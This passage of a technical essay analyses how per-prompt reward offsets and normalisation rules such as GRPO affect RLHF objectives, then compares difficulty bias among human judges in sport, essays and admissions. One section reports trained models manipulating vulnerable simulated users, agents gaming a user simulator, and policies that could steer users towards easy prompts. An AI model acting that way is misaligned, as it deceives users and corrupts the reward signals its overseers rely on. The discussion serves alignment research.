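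Knox and colleagues suggest that labellers may do so. On their account, people judge a choice by its long-run regret, which is how much it reduces what an ideal policy could still achieve from that point. Ideal answers to E and H are worth 9 and 8, so a labeller with perfect foresight would score the response that leads to H one point lower than the one that leads to E. Knox and colleagues prove that always picking the response with the highest immediate score also maximises the total, whatever the discount, if the best score in every state is 0, as it is for exact regret. One-turn training on such scores would therefore give the right long-run behaviour.

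The premise is less certain for chat. In the 2022 paper, regret predicted people's preferences better than summed reward did, but the participants were judging a delivery vehicle on a small grid. A labeller who reads one response from a chat model finds it much harder to predict the user's next question.

Learned scores also don't satisfy the theorem exactly. In small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared summing the learned scores with picking the highest score at each step. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the better method was the one predicted from whether the agent could gain points by going round a loop.

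Labellers could instead compare complete conversations. The 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues shows that unlimited such comparisons, with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, determine the rewards up to potential-based shaping and the rewards for events that never occur. Neither of these ambiguities can change which policy is best. Comparing single responses to the same prompt leaves an arbitrary offset on every prompt, and these offsets can change which policy is best.

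Such data are harder to train on directly. DPO works because the term β log Z(x) cancels between two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) points out that this term depends on the current state, so it no longer cancels over several turns. Once two conversations have diverged, they contain different prompts with different values of Z.

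### Refusing, clarifying and setting tasks

A policy can't avoid a difficult prompt by refusing or abstaining, because either one is still a response to that prompt. Suppose refusing H is worth 2 and the reward model has an offset of −5 on H. The refusal then scores −3, and the answers worth 1, 3 and 8 score −4, −2 and 3, so the order hasn't changed.

The offset does matter if the developer scores refusals by a separate rule, such as giving each one 0. With the offset, the reference policy averages −1 on H, so a policy that can't do better gains by refusing, even though its answers are worth 4 on average and a refusal is worth only 2. A refusal can also change the next prompt, if the user responds by asking for something easier.

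The value of a clarifying question depends on what comes next. For the user who asks when the match starts, the best immediate answer is to give both times, worth 7. Suppose asking which match they mean loses 0.5 points for the delay, and the policy then gives the right time, worth 8. The total is 7.5, so asking is better. But if the policy always answers the follow-up correctly, subtracting the mean leaves 0 for that turn, and asking looks much worse than giving both times. The reward levels also have to be accurate. If the reward model scores every answer to the follow-up 1 point too low, the total for asking falls to 6.5 and the policy learns not to ask.

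*UserRL* (2025) accounts for turns like this, where the policy explores now and the benefit comes later. It gives each turn its own reward, and one of its training options also credits a turn with the discounted rewards that follow, so the credit depends on the levels of the later scores.

Some systems have a language model, the proposer, write the tasks that it or another model trains on. The proposer's response is then the solver's prompt. If the proposer were rewarded with the solver's absolute score, it would do best by setting trivial tasks. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) instead rewards the proposer with minus the solver's average score. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) draws on an earlier robotics method that rewards the proposer when the solver fails.

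These methods use the level of the solver's score directly. In the example, the proposer would get −8 for setting E and −4 for setting H, so it would set H. An offset of 5 on H would lower that reward to −9, and the proposer would set E instead. Mean-subtracted scores would not help the proposer choose between tasks, because the solver's average would be 0 on every task. The solver can still ignore offsets if it trains only on its own answers, since it doesn't choose its tasks.

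Where a program can check the answers, the average is the fraction of attempts that succeed, which has the same meaning on every task. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common rule that gives the proposer a reward of 1 minus this fraction, but only for tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and zero for a task never solved, which discourages impossible tasks. *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which one model both sets and solves the tasks, rewards the proposer for how much the solver is likely to learn, so difficulty matters only insofar as it affects learning.

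### Evidence from trained models

There is little direct evidence that trained language models steer users towards easier questions, so the argument is still mainly theoretical. The closest result comes from *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trained agents in conversation with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user's wording was very predictable, agents earned higher rewards and earned them sooner than when it was more varied, but their real competence declined. *LOGIGEN* attributes this to habits that exploit the simulator, such as phrasing that draws out extra hints or more favourable replies. Extra hints make the agent's later prompts easier, but the gap between reward and competence doesn't show how much of the problem came from such steering rather than other quirks of the simulator.

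*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. The models didn't influence which users they met, but a policy that can tell which users are easy to please has one of the abilities it would need to seek them out.

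Training one turn at a time may not completely remove the incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs, using a toy model of content recommendation. When meta-learning was added, an outer process that adjusts how the system learns, the system could improve its results by changing its users. A developer who keeps the chatbot version with the best average ratings is also running an outer process of this kind. A version that attracts easier questions may be kept, even if its training never rewarded it for influencing the next prompt.

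## How each scoring rule weights easy and hard prompts in training

Training changes the policy through thousands of small updates, each computed from a few sampled responses. A prompt offset leaves the best policy unchanged but can make these updates noisier. A rule that rescales each prompt's scores also changes the average direction of the updates.

### Offsets and noise

The simplest update rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The algorithm samples a response y to prompt x and computes ∇log π(y|x), the direction in which to move the network's weights to make that response more likely. It then moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the score. On average the update is

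E_x E_y [r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)]

which equals the gradient of the expected reward V(π).

An offset c(x) adds c(x) · E_y[∇log π(y|x)] to a prompt's average update. Since ∇log π is ∇π divided by π,

E_y[∇log π(y|x)] = Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the responses must add up to 1, so no update can raise them all. The extra term is therefore zero on average, though not for any one sampled response.

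Suppose the policy still answers like the reference policy, and a developer subtracts the global mean of 6 from every score. The responses to E, the temperature conversion, now score +1, +2 and +3, and the responses to H, the proof, score −5, −3 and +2. If the algorithm samples the worst conversion, it makes that response more likely, although both of the others are at least as good. On H, it makes two of the three responses less likely when it samples them. Over many samples, the part of these updates shared by all of a prompt's responses cancels, leaving −1, 0 and +1 on E and −3, −1 and +4 on H, as if the developer had subtracted each prompt's mean.

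The table shows how noisy the updates are in the meantime, measured as the average squared distance between an update from a single response and the average update. It assumes a policy with one adjustable number per response.

| Subtracted from each score | Variance on E | Variance on H |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.9 | 13.6 |
| The global mean, 6 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| The prompt's own mean | 0.2 | 2.9 |

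An offset can also reduce the noise. Adding 4 to H's scores gives both prompts a mean of 8, so subtracting the global mean works as well as subtracting each prompt's own mean. Subtracting 4 from H's scores, by contrast, raises the variances under a global mean to 10.9 and 13.6.

This noise may matter less in practice than the table suggests. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a method that samples one response per prompt, subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, using a Bradley–Terry reward model whose offset for each prompt was not determined by the preference data. The trained model scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark with this method and 46.8 with GRPO, which used four responses per prompt. It scored 44.6 with RLOO, which subtracts the mean score of the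 other responses to the same prompt, and 45.1 with ReMax, which subtracts the score of the model's most predictable response.

The batch-mean method should have done worst if noise from offsets were the main obstacle. Large batches probably average out much of that noise, and using one response per prompt leaves room for more prompts in each batch. The batch-mean method, RLOO and ReMax all aim to maximize the same expected reward, so their differences in performance don't come from a changed objective. Each method has only one score, so a two-point gap could also be due to chance.

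### Critics and clipping

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard algorithm for training on human preferences, uses a second network called a critic. The critic learns to predict the score the policy will get, and PPO subtracts this prediction from the actual score to get the advantage. A perfect critic would predict 8 on E and 4 on H, which would remove any offset.

However, a critic has to learn the offsets first. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm invariant if two reward functions that differ only by prompt offsets produce identical updates from the same batch. They prove that DPO is invariant and that PPO is not if its critic starts from the same weights under both reward functions. In the simplest case, the two reward functions give the same advantages only if the critic's predictions under them differ by exactly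 the offset.

This theorem applies to individual updates. A critic error that depends only on the prompt cancels on average, like any other offset, so it makes PPO slower and less precise but doesn't change the objective. Some developers start the critic from the reward model's weights, which may also help because those weights already encode the offsets.

Clipping makes the cancellation inexact. PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from one batch of responses. Once a response with a positive advantage has become, say, 20 percent more likely than when it was sampled, the algorithm stops raising its probability. It also stops lowering the probability of a response with a negative advantage once that probability has fallen far enough. An offset can change the sign of an advantage, and therefore which limit applies.

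Suppose a batch contains all three responses to E, and the developer subtracts the global mean. The response worth 9 has the largest advantage and reaches its limit first. The remaining pushes are +1 on the 7 and +2 on the 8. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes make the 9 less likely. If the developer had subtracted E's own mean instead, the remaining pushes would be −1 on the 7 and 0 on the 8, which would still make the 9 more likely.

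Wu and colleagues' alternative, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and scales the update by the difference between their rewards, so the offset cancels without a critic. They compared it with PPO on summarising forum posts and answering questions, using policies of up to 6 billion parameters. P3O reached higher rewards than PPO for the same drift from the starting policy on question answering, and GPT-4 preferred its responses to PPO's 57.0 percent of the time. Both methods maximise the same penalised reward, so the gain has to come from better optimisation. But P3O also updates on whole responses, while PPO updates token by token, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of removing offsets.

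Most current methods for training reasoning models replace the critic with a per-prompt baseline, such as the mean score of a group of responses to the same prompt.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO uses the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as a baseline. Suppose the policy attempts a mathematics problem eight times, and a program marks each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If one answer is right, the group's mean is 0.125 and its standard deviation is 0.33. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward, which gives 0.875 for the right answer and −0.125 for each wrong one, and then divides by the standard deviation, which gives +2.65 and −0.38. It multiplies the gradient for every token in a response by the result for that response. If four of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

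To see what the division does on average, let p be the policy's probability of answering a prompt correctly. Expected reward on that prompt is p, so the average update after mean subtraction points along ∇p. With a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it gives

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

Mean subtraction therefore maximises the average success rate, while GRPO in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several other methods also amount to maximising some increasing function of p. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers and gives each prompt equal total weight, approximately maximises log p. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximises the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

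The slope of each function is the weight the method gives to a small improvement in a prompt's success rate.

| Method (large groups) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Rejection sampling | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Also divide by the variance | 101 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 101 |

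Liu and colleagues call GRPO's pattern a question-level difficulty bias. GRPO gives as much extra weight to a prompt the policy almost always gets right as to one it almost always gets wrong. Rejection sampling, by contrast, favours hard prompts over easy ones.

These weights matter when the network can improve on one prompt or another but not both. Suppose it can raise one prompt's success rate from 50 to 70 percent or another's from 1 to 11 percent. The first choice adds twice as many correct answers, but it raises GRPO's implied objective by 0.41, while the second raises it by 0.48, so GRPO favors the second.

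Multiplying each prompt's values by a different factor would violate Whitfill and Slocum's condition for keeping policies in the same order, even if the factors were fixed. GRPO's factors change as the policy learns, so its implied objective also isn't the expected value of any fixed score.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. They add that the choice doesn't change the optimum if the network can learn every prompt perfectly, since all the functions are highest when every success rate is 1. They compare it to choosing between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task. A developer who cares more about solving new kinds of problem than about average accuracy could reasonably give rare successes extra weight, but would have little reason to give the same weight to prompts the policy already solves 99 percent of the time.

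GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than mean subtraction alone, but a group whose answers are all right or all wrong still produces no update. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain both effects in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update for a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect answers. The update is largest when the answers split evenly. Without the division, it would be proportional to the standard deviation squared, which falls faster towards the extremes. For a policy with a single adjustable number per prompt, the average update at a success rate of 0.5 is 25 times as large as at 0.01 under mean subtraction alone, but only 5 times as large under GRPO.

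### Small groups weaken the effect

The weight of 10 at p = 0.01 assumes a very large group. With eight attempts, 92 percent of groups on such a prompt contain no success and produce no update. When there is one success, its advantage is √7, or 2.65, however rare success is on that prompt. Averaging over all possible groups gives effective weights of 2.6 at p = 0.01, 2.3 at p = 0.1 and 1.9 at p = 0.5. So with groups of eight, GRPO weights a prompt with a 1 percent success rate 1.4 times as heavily as one with a 50 percent success rate, compared with 5 times under the large-group formula.

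*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) also describes this limit. Among groups with mixed results, correct answers to hard prompts get smaller advantages on average than the true mean and standard deviation would give them. At p = 0.01, the true values give a correct answer an advantage of 9.95, while a lone success in a group of eight gets 2.65. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't fix this, because it is estimated from the same small sample.

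Bay and Yearick estimated this effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that a Llama model had attempted 64 times each. Here, a prompt is extreme if its success rate is below 10 percent or above 90 percent. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation would raise the extreme prompts' share of the total update from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In a simulation with groups of eight, it raised the share only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent. At that group size, 44 percent of prompts would produce no update. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, replaces such groups with fresh samples.

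The simulation also followed 6,000 prompts through 150 training steps. The quarter that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 without dividing by the standard deviation. This isn't yet evidence about language models, because each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so improving one never made another worse. Dividing by the standard deviation also at least doubles every update, because the standard deviation of right-or-wrong scores is never above 0.5. Some of GRPO's lead may therefore come from an effectively higher learning rate.

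### Group or batch normalisation

A developer can avoid the reweighting by subtracting each group's mean but dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation. This scales every prompt's update by the same factor, which preserves the five-to-one preference for improving H.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes algorithms that normalise within the group and then within the batch. If the first step divides by the group's standard deviation, the second can't undo the resulting reweighting of prompts, because it applies the same adjustment to every prompt.

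Experiments on right-or-wrong tasks mostly favour not dividing by the group's standard deviation, though by very different amounts. The largest gap comes from *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 85 percent accuracy without the division and 60 percent with it. With the division, it also solved fewer problems at least once in 32 attempts (86 percent against 94), so the extra weight on rare successes didn't help it find more of them. But a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the division, at 86 percent accuracy against 84.

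*Part I* (2025), which tests common training tricks for reasoning models, found that combining group means with a batch standard deviation, rather than a group standard deviation, gave clearly better accuracy on two Qwen base models. It attributes this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. If that is right, much of the benefit comes from step size, and a lower learning rate might have helped the group version too. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, compared normalising over the group, over a minibatch (a small part of the batch) and not at all, and found no significant difference in accuracy or in how response length grew.

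Hu and colleagues tested the same combination on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to solve mathematics problems with Python. The model averaged 24.10 percent over several competition benchmarks with this combination, compared with 22.58 with GRPO and 21.85 with PPO. Their version also used a different formula from GRPO's to measure drift from the reference policy, so normalisation may not account for the whole gain.

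Hu and colleagues' most striking result comes from training on only 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95.0 percent on those problems but got none of the following year's right, while their method, with batch normalisation, reached 71.0 percent on the training problems and 2.5 percent on the new ones. With 16 attempts per new problem, the success rate was 0.4 percent for GRPO and 40.0 percent for their method. They attribute GRPO's poor results on new problems to its rewarding answers merely for being better than other answers to the same prompt. But GRPO had also fitted the 30 training problems much more closely, so stopping its training at 71 percent would have made the comparison fairer.

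Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, the best-known version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. They also removed the division of each response's loss by its length. Their model then wrote much shorter incorrect answers, which fits the change in length weighting better than the change in difficulty weighting. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about the objective or the noise that results from dividing by the standard deviation.

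When both methods in a comparison use the group mean as a baseline, they remove offsets equally well, so any real difference between them must come from how they weight prompts, how large their steps are, or how noisy the estimated standard deviations are.

### When scores aren't just right or wrong

With graded scores, a small standard deviation may mean that all the responses are about equally good, rather than that the prompt is very easy or very hard. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of responses, one with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After standardisation, both sets of scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so an improvement of 0.1 in the second group counts as much as a change from the worst possible score to the best in the first.

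It then compared GRPO's rule with one that subtracts the mean and multiplies every result by 6. The second version improved faster and reached a higher peak reward, as one would expect, since its objective is the average reward. However, multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing every group by about 0.17, so if typical standard deviations were far from that, the two runs also differed in step size.

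*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model after its initial text training, drops the division by the group's standard deviation because its reward signal is noisy. With that division, a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it scores 1.0 or 0.1 above the others, about 3.9 times what a success gets when half the group succeeds. If a judging model mistakenly gives one response in an otherwise tied group an extra 0.1, GRPO turns that error into one of the largest advantages in the batch. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead would still give larger score gaps larger advantages.

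Ranks avoid this sensitivity to outliers, and they reweight prompts only when scores are graded. On right-or-wrong tasks, if a fixed reference policy succeeds with probability q, a correct answer has rank 1 − q/2 and a wrong answer has rank (1 − q)/2. The gap is one half on every prompt, so training on ranks gives every prompt the same weight, as training on raw scores does.

When responses are ranked against a fixed reference policy, a prompt also loses influence as the policy improves on it. Once the policy's responses beat 90 percent of the reference policy's, their rank can rise by at most 0.1. GRPO instead compares each response with its current group and rescales the remaining differences to the usual size.

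Ranks have a computational advantage when training penalises drift. When ties are negligible, the reference policy's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so Z(x), the normalising number in the formula for the optimal policy, always equals β(e^(1/β) − 1). Matrenok and colleagues use this in their quantile method to train on single responses instead of pairs. Using ranks also changes the objective, because the policy now maximises its win rate against the reference policy, with the usual penalty for drift. Training on Balashankar and colleagues' ranks has a similar objective, so a higher win rate afterwards doesn't show that updates have become less noisy.

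### Scores relative to a reference answer

Some methods compare each response with one reference answer to the same prompt. If the method subtracts the reference answer's score, that score is an ordinary prompt offset, whether the reference answer is good or bad. It can change the noise in the updates but not the objective. Earlier work called these differences contrastive rewards and credited them with reducing variance in PPO.

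*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) instead scores an answer by its probability of beating the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is the middle one on each prompt and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probabilities. The best answer then scores 0.73 on E and 0.99 on H, while the middle answers score 0.50. The gains are 0.23 and 0.49, so improving H raises the score about twice as much as improving E, rather than five times as much.

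A very good reference answer can leave the policy with almost nothing to learn from. If the reference answer on H is the one worth 8, improving from 1 to 3 raises the probability of winning only from 0.001 to 0.007. The same improvement would raise it much more against a weaker reference answer. The probability curve also flattens at high scores, which *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* presents as a safeguard because it limits what a policy can gain by exploiting flaws in the reward model. The flattening at low scores has no such benefit on prompts where the policy isn't good enough yet.

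The comparison also complicates the use of a critic, because the score depends on the quality of a reference answer that the policy isn't given. A critic that isn't given the reference answer must estimate its quality, and errors in that estimate add noise, while a critic that is given it has information the policy lacks. Methods that use the group mean as a baseline avoid this problem because every response in the group is compared with the same reference answer.

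### When an offset attaches to a format

The offsets discussed so far add the same amount to every response to a prompt. But a reward model reads the prompt and response together, and nothing forces it to separate the prompt's effect on the score from the response's. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an offset for a kind of prompt can become a bonus for responses in a particular format.

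Suppose a reward model has an offset of 4 on requests like H, and every training response to them is a numbered, step-by-step analysis. The reward model may give the 4 points for the numbered steps. The comparisons don't penalise this, because both responses in each pair have the same format. But if the policy answers E with a numbered analysis worth 7, the response scores 11 and beats the plain conversion worth 9. Because the bonus changes the order of responses to the same prompt, no per-prompt baseline can remove it.

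Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompts and responses in 20 formats to look for this problem. A reward model trained in the ordinary way gave technical articles unusually high scores. For a prompt asking for an advertising slogan about healthy eating, it scored a technical article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15).

Their remedy, prompt bias calibration, adds a small layer that reads the network's internal state at the end of the prompt and predicts an offset C(x). During reward-model training, a penalty pulls the scores of both responses towards C(x):

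(r(x, y_c) − C(x))² + (r(x, y_r) − C(x))²

During policy training, they subtract C(x) from the score. After calibration, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the technical article −5.76.

The subtraction takes the same amount from both responses, so it can't have caused that reversal. The penalty must have changed the reward model itself. If C(x) could always match the average of the two scores, the penalty would equal half the squared gap between them, and it would discourage large gaps without pulling the scores for different prompts to the same level. It probably helps by favouring scores whose common part the network can predict from the prompt alone, without seeing the response's format. But it lowered accuracy on a benchmark of chat comparisons, where the calibrated reward model picked the better response 74.0 percent of the time, against 89.7 percent for the ordinary one. The calibrated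 model did slightly better on reasoning.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7b with PPO on each reward model. The last column adds a correction for reward models' tendency to favour long responses.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | Prompt calibration | Prompt and length calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.82 | 43.84 | 45.94 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 29.53 | 31.61 | 31.57 |
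| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 31.65 | 30.99 | 32.04 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 36.57 | 38.50 | 38.75 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 3.09 | 2.98 | 3.67 |

Prompt calibration alone improved scores on two of the five tests, barely changed the MMLU score, and slightly lowered scores on the other two, including the only test of conversation. The combined version beat the ordinary reward model on all five, but it also corrects for length, and correcting for length alone raised the TruthfulQA score to 39.43.

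Two changes could explain any gain from prompt calibration. The first, subtracting C(x), only makes the critic easier to train and the updates less noisy. The second, retraining the reward model with the penalty, changes which responses score higher and therefore changes the objective. Training a policy on the retrained reward model without subtracting C(x) would separate the two effects. If the results stayed the same, the gain would have come from the retrained reward model.

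## How judges in sport, schools and hiring handle difficulty

Reward models learn from human judgements, so if people mark answers to hard prompts more generously or more harshly, the learned scores can show the same bias. Sports judges, examiners and employers have long had to compare performances on tasks of unequal difficulty, and they can make two opposite errors. They may overlook difficulty and credit a performer with skill when the task was merely easy. Or they may reward difficulty twice, by raising the mark for quality because the task was hard when the scoring system already gives separate credit for difficulty.

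If two equally able groups take different tests, and one group averages 80 percent while the other averages 40, the second test was harder. An employer who prefers someone who scored 80 percent on the first test to someone who scored 60 percent on the second overlooks that difficulty. Gymnastics has a separate score for difficulty, so a judge rewards difficulty twice if two gymnasts make the same faults and the one with the harder routine gets a higher execution mark.

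Ignoring difficulty is a mistake only when the aim is to judge the performer. A rater judging absolute quality would be wrong to raise the mark of an answer to H, the proof, because proofs are hard.

### Execution marks in gymnastics

After a judging controversy at the 2004 Olympics, the international gymnastics federation began giving each routine two scores from separate panels. Bučar Pajek, Kovač and colleagues, in *The Judging of Artistry Component*, describe panels of two judges for difficulty and five for execution at the 2011 World Championships. The difficulty score starts at 0 and has no upper limit, while the execution score starts at 10 and falls with each fault. The final mark is the sum of the two, minus any penalties.

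Morgan and Rotthoff (2014), in *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score*, looked for a link between difficulty and execution scores at the 2009 gymnastics World Championships in London. There was no team competition that year and the starting order was random, so the strongest gymnasts didn't all compete late, when judges may be more generous. After controlling for known biases, such as extra points for athletes the judges recognise, Morgan and Rotthoff found that gymnasts with harder routines received higher execution scores. They call this difficulty bias, though they acknowledge "some identification challenges".

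Rotthoff (2020), in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, repeated the analysis on 1,239 performances from the 2013 championships in Antwerp, which had the same format. He measured both scores in standard deviations from each event's average, because typical marks differ between events such as the vault and the beam. His most demanding model has a separate constant for each of 392 gymnasts, so in effect it tests whether a gymnast gets better execution marks on the apparatus where their routine is harder relative to the field.

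For women, the part of the execution score that varied with difficulty d was

0.195d − 0.147d²

For men, neither term was distinguishable from zero. The women's and men's slopes at average difficulty differ by only about two standard errors, so the evidence that the sexes differ is not very strong.

Under the formula, gymnasts with easy routines gain the most from added difficulty. Going from one standard deviation below average difficulty to the average adds 0.34 standard deviations to the execution score. Going from the average to one standard deviation above it adds only 0.05, or about 0.05 points on the uneven bars, and the predicted execution score starts to fall once difficulty is more than 0.66 standard deviations above average. Rotthoff calculates that Larisa Iordache, who came fourth in the women's all-around, would have gained enough execution points to come third if her bars routine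 had been one standard deviation harder. But if her routine was already harder than average, which seems likely for a gymnast of her standing, the formula would give her almost no extra execution points.

Skill could produce the same pattern without any bias. Better gymnasts attempt harder routines and perform them more cleanly. A separate constant for each gymnast removes differences in overall ability, but a bars specialist will still have a harder routine and cleaner execution on the bars than on other apparatus. Rotthoff also found that execution marks rose more steeply with difficulty for women from the countries with the strongest reputations. He interprets this as a larger bonus from the judges, but these women may be the best at performing hard routines.

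A failed routine can also lower both scores. The difficulty panel credits what the gymnast actually performs, so if a fall breaks up a sequence, she may lose difficulty points as well as execution points. The lowest difficulty score in the data was 6.4 standard deviations below average, and the lowest execution score was 9.1 below. A few such failures could explain much of the steep lower part of the women's curve.

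The result for men doesn't show that their judges ignored difficulty, either. Difficult routines are harder to perform cleanly, which should lower execution scores, and a bias in favour of difficulty could have cancelled this effect. Rotthoff agrees that the ideal test would assign difficulty at random, but gymnasts choose their own routines.

### Diving and the problem of skill

In diving, the international federation sets a degree of difficulty for each dive in advance, so a badly performed dive keeps its rating. Judges mark the execution from 0 to 10, and the total of the marks that count is multiplied by the degree of difficulty.

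McGee (2025), in *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks*, analysed about 38,000 dives by American high-school students. She measured each diver's ability by their average score before it was multiplied by the dive's difficulty, then compared each dive with that average. A typical dive scored about 16 points before this multiplication. The median dive with a difficulty of 1.5 scored 1.87 points above the diver's average, and the median dive with a difficulty of 3 or more scored 3.04 points below it.

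This is the opposite of the pattern in women's gymnastics, and McGee doubts that harsh judging explains it. Divers have usually practised their easy dives for longer, and some attempt hard dives that are beyond them. Dives rated 1.8 were an exception to the pattern. They scored slightly worse than those rated 2.3, probably because most dives rated 1.8 or 1.9 involve twists, which tend to score badly.

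But judges could still be favouring difficult dives. Suppose a diver's execution deserves a 6 on an easy dive and a 4.5 on a hard one, and the judges add half a point to the hard one for its difficulty. The marks are then 6 and 5, so the hard dive still gets the lower mark even though the judges were too generous to it.

Separating bias from skill requires a measure of execution that doesn't come from the judges. McGee describes earlier work that used video to measure splash height, distance from the board and angle of entry. Trained judges' scores agreed closely with these measurements, while untrained judges' scores were unreliable. If hard dives got higher marks than easy dives with the same measurements, that would be much better evidence of difficulty bias than either kind of comparison with a performer's average. Even then, someone would have to check that the same splash or angle indicates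 equally good execution in both kinds of dive.

### Essay prompts that look hard

Essay markers usually give a single mark, with no separate credit for difficulty. Hamp-Lyons and Mathias reported in 1994 that essays tended to receive higher marks on prompts that experts judged to be harder.

One possible explanation is that markers made allowances for the harder prompts. Another is that the experts misjudged the difficulty, since a prompt that looks demanding may give writers more to say. A third, if candidates can choose their prompt, is that better writers choose the ones that look harder.

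Assigning prompts at random would rule out the third explanation but not the other two. To test whether markers make allowances for difficulty, researchers could give two groups of markers the same essays on the same prompt, but tell one group that candidates usually find the prompt hard and the other that candidates usually find it easy. Any systematic difference in the marks would then come from what the markers believed about difficulty.

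### Taking easy success at face value

Studies of selection have mostly looked for the opposite error, which psychologists connect with correspondence bias. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines this bias as the tendency to infer lasting traits from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. *Correspondence Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Gino, Moore and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2010) reported four studies in which selectors favoured people who had done well only because of lenient grading or an easy task.

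The same four researchers then tested professionals in *Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013). They asked 23 members of a university's admissions staff to admit four of nine fictional applicants to a business school. The applicants came from colleges with different average grades, and each applicant's average was 0.3 points below, equal to or 0.3 points above the college's. The researchers told the staff that the colleges were similar in quality and selectivity, and each file stated how far the applicant was from the college average. If the staff had fully allowed for differences in grading standards, the three rows below would be the same.

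| College's average grade | Admitted if 0.3 below average | Admitted if average | Admitted if 0.3 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (strict) | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| 3.0 | 4% | 57% | 87% |
| 3.6 (lenient) | 30% | 91% | 96% |

Admissions staff seem to have corrected for about half of the difference in grading between colleges. A below-average student from a lenient college did slightly better than an above-average student from a strict one, and Swift and colleagues conclude that a college with high grades helped an applicant as much as being above average did. However, the colleges' averages varied by 1.2 points and the applicants' positions relative to those averages by only 0.6, so per grade point, the college's average affected admission about half as much as the applicant's relative position.

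Executives did better on a similar task. Swift and colleagues asked 129 of them to rate twelve fictional airport managers on a seven-point scale. Historically, 85 percent of flights had left on time at half the airports and 70 percent at the others. Each manager's on-time rate was 5 percentage points below the airport's historical rate, equal to it, or 5 points above it. Managers at the more punctual airports were rated about half a point higher for the same relative performance, but beating the airport's historical rate by 5 percentage points raised a manager's rating by about 1.3 points. By the same calculation as before, the executives failed to adjust for only about a seventh of the difference between airports.

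Some of that may not be an error. Going from 85 to 90 percent removes a third of late departures, while going from 70 to 75 removes a sixth, so the first improvement could be more impressive. Swift and colleagues designed their third study to avoid this ambiguity.

In that study, participants saw how well six contestants had guessed people's weights from photographs. For three contestants, chosen at random, a guess counted as right if it was within 4 pounds. For the other three, it counted if it was within 30 pounds. Participants knew this and could see every guess and every true weight. They then bet on three contestants for a second round, in which the limit was 10 pounds for everyone. Of the 156 participants in the analysis, 82 percent picked more contestants from the leniently graded group than from the strictly graded group.

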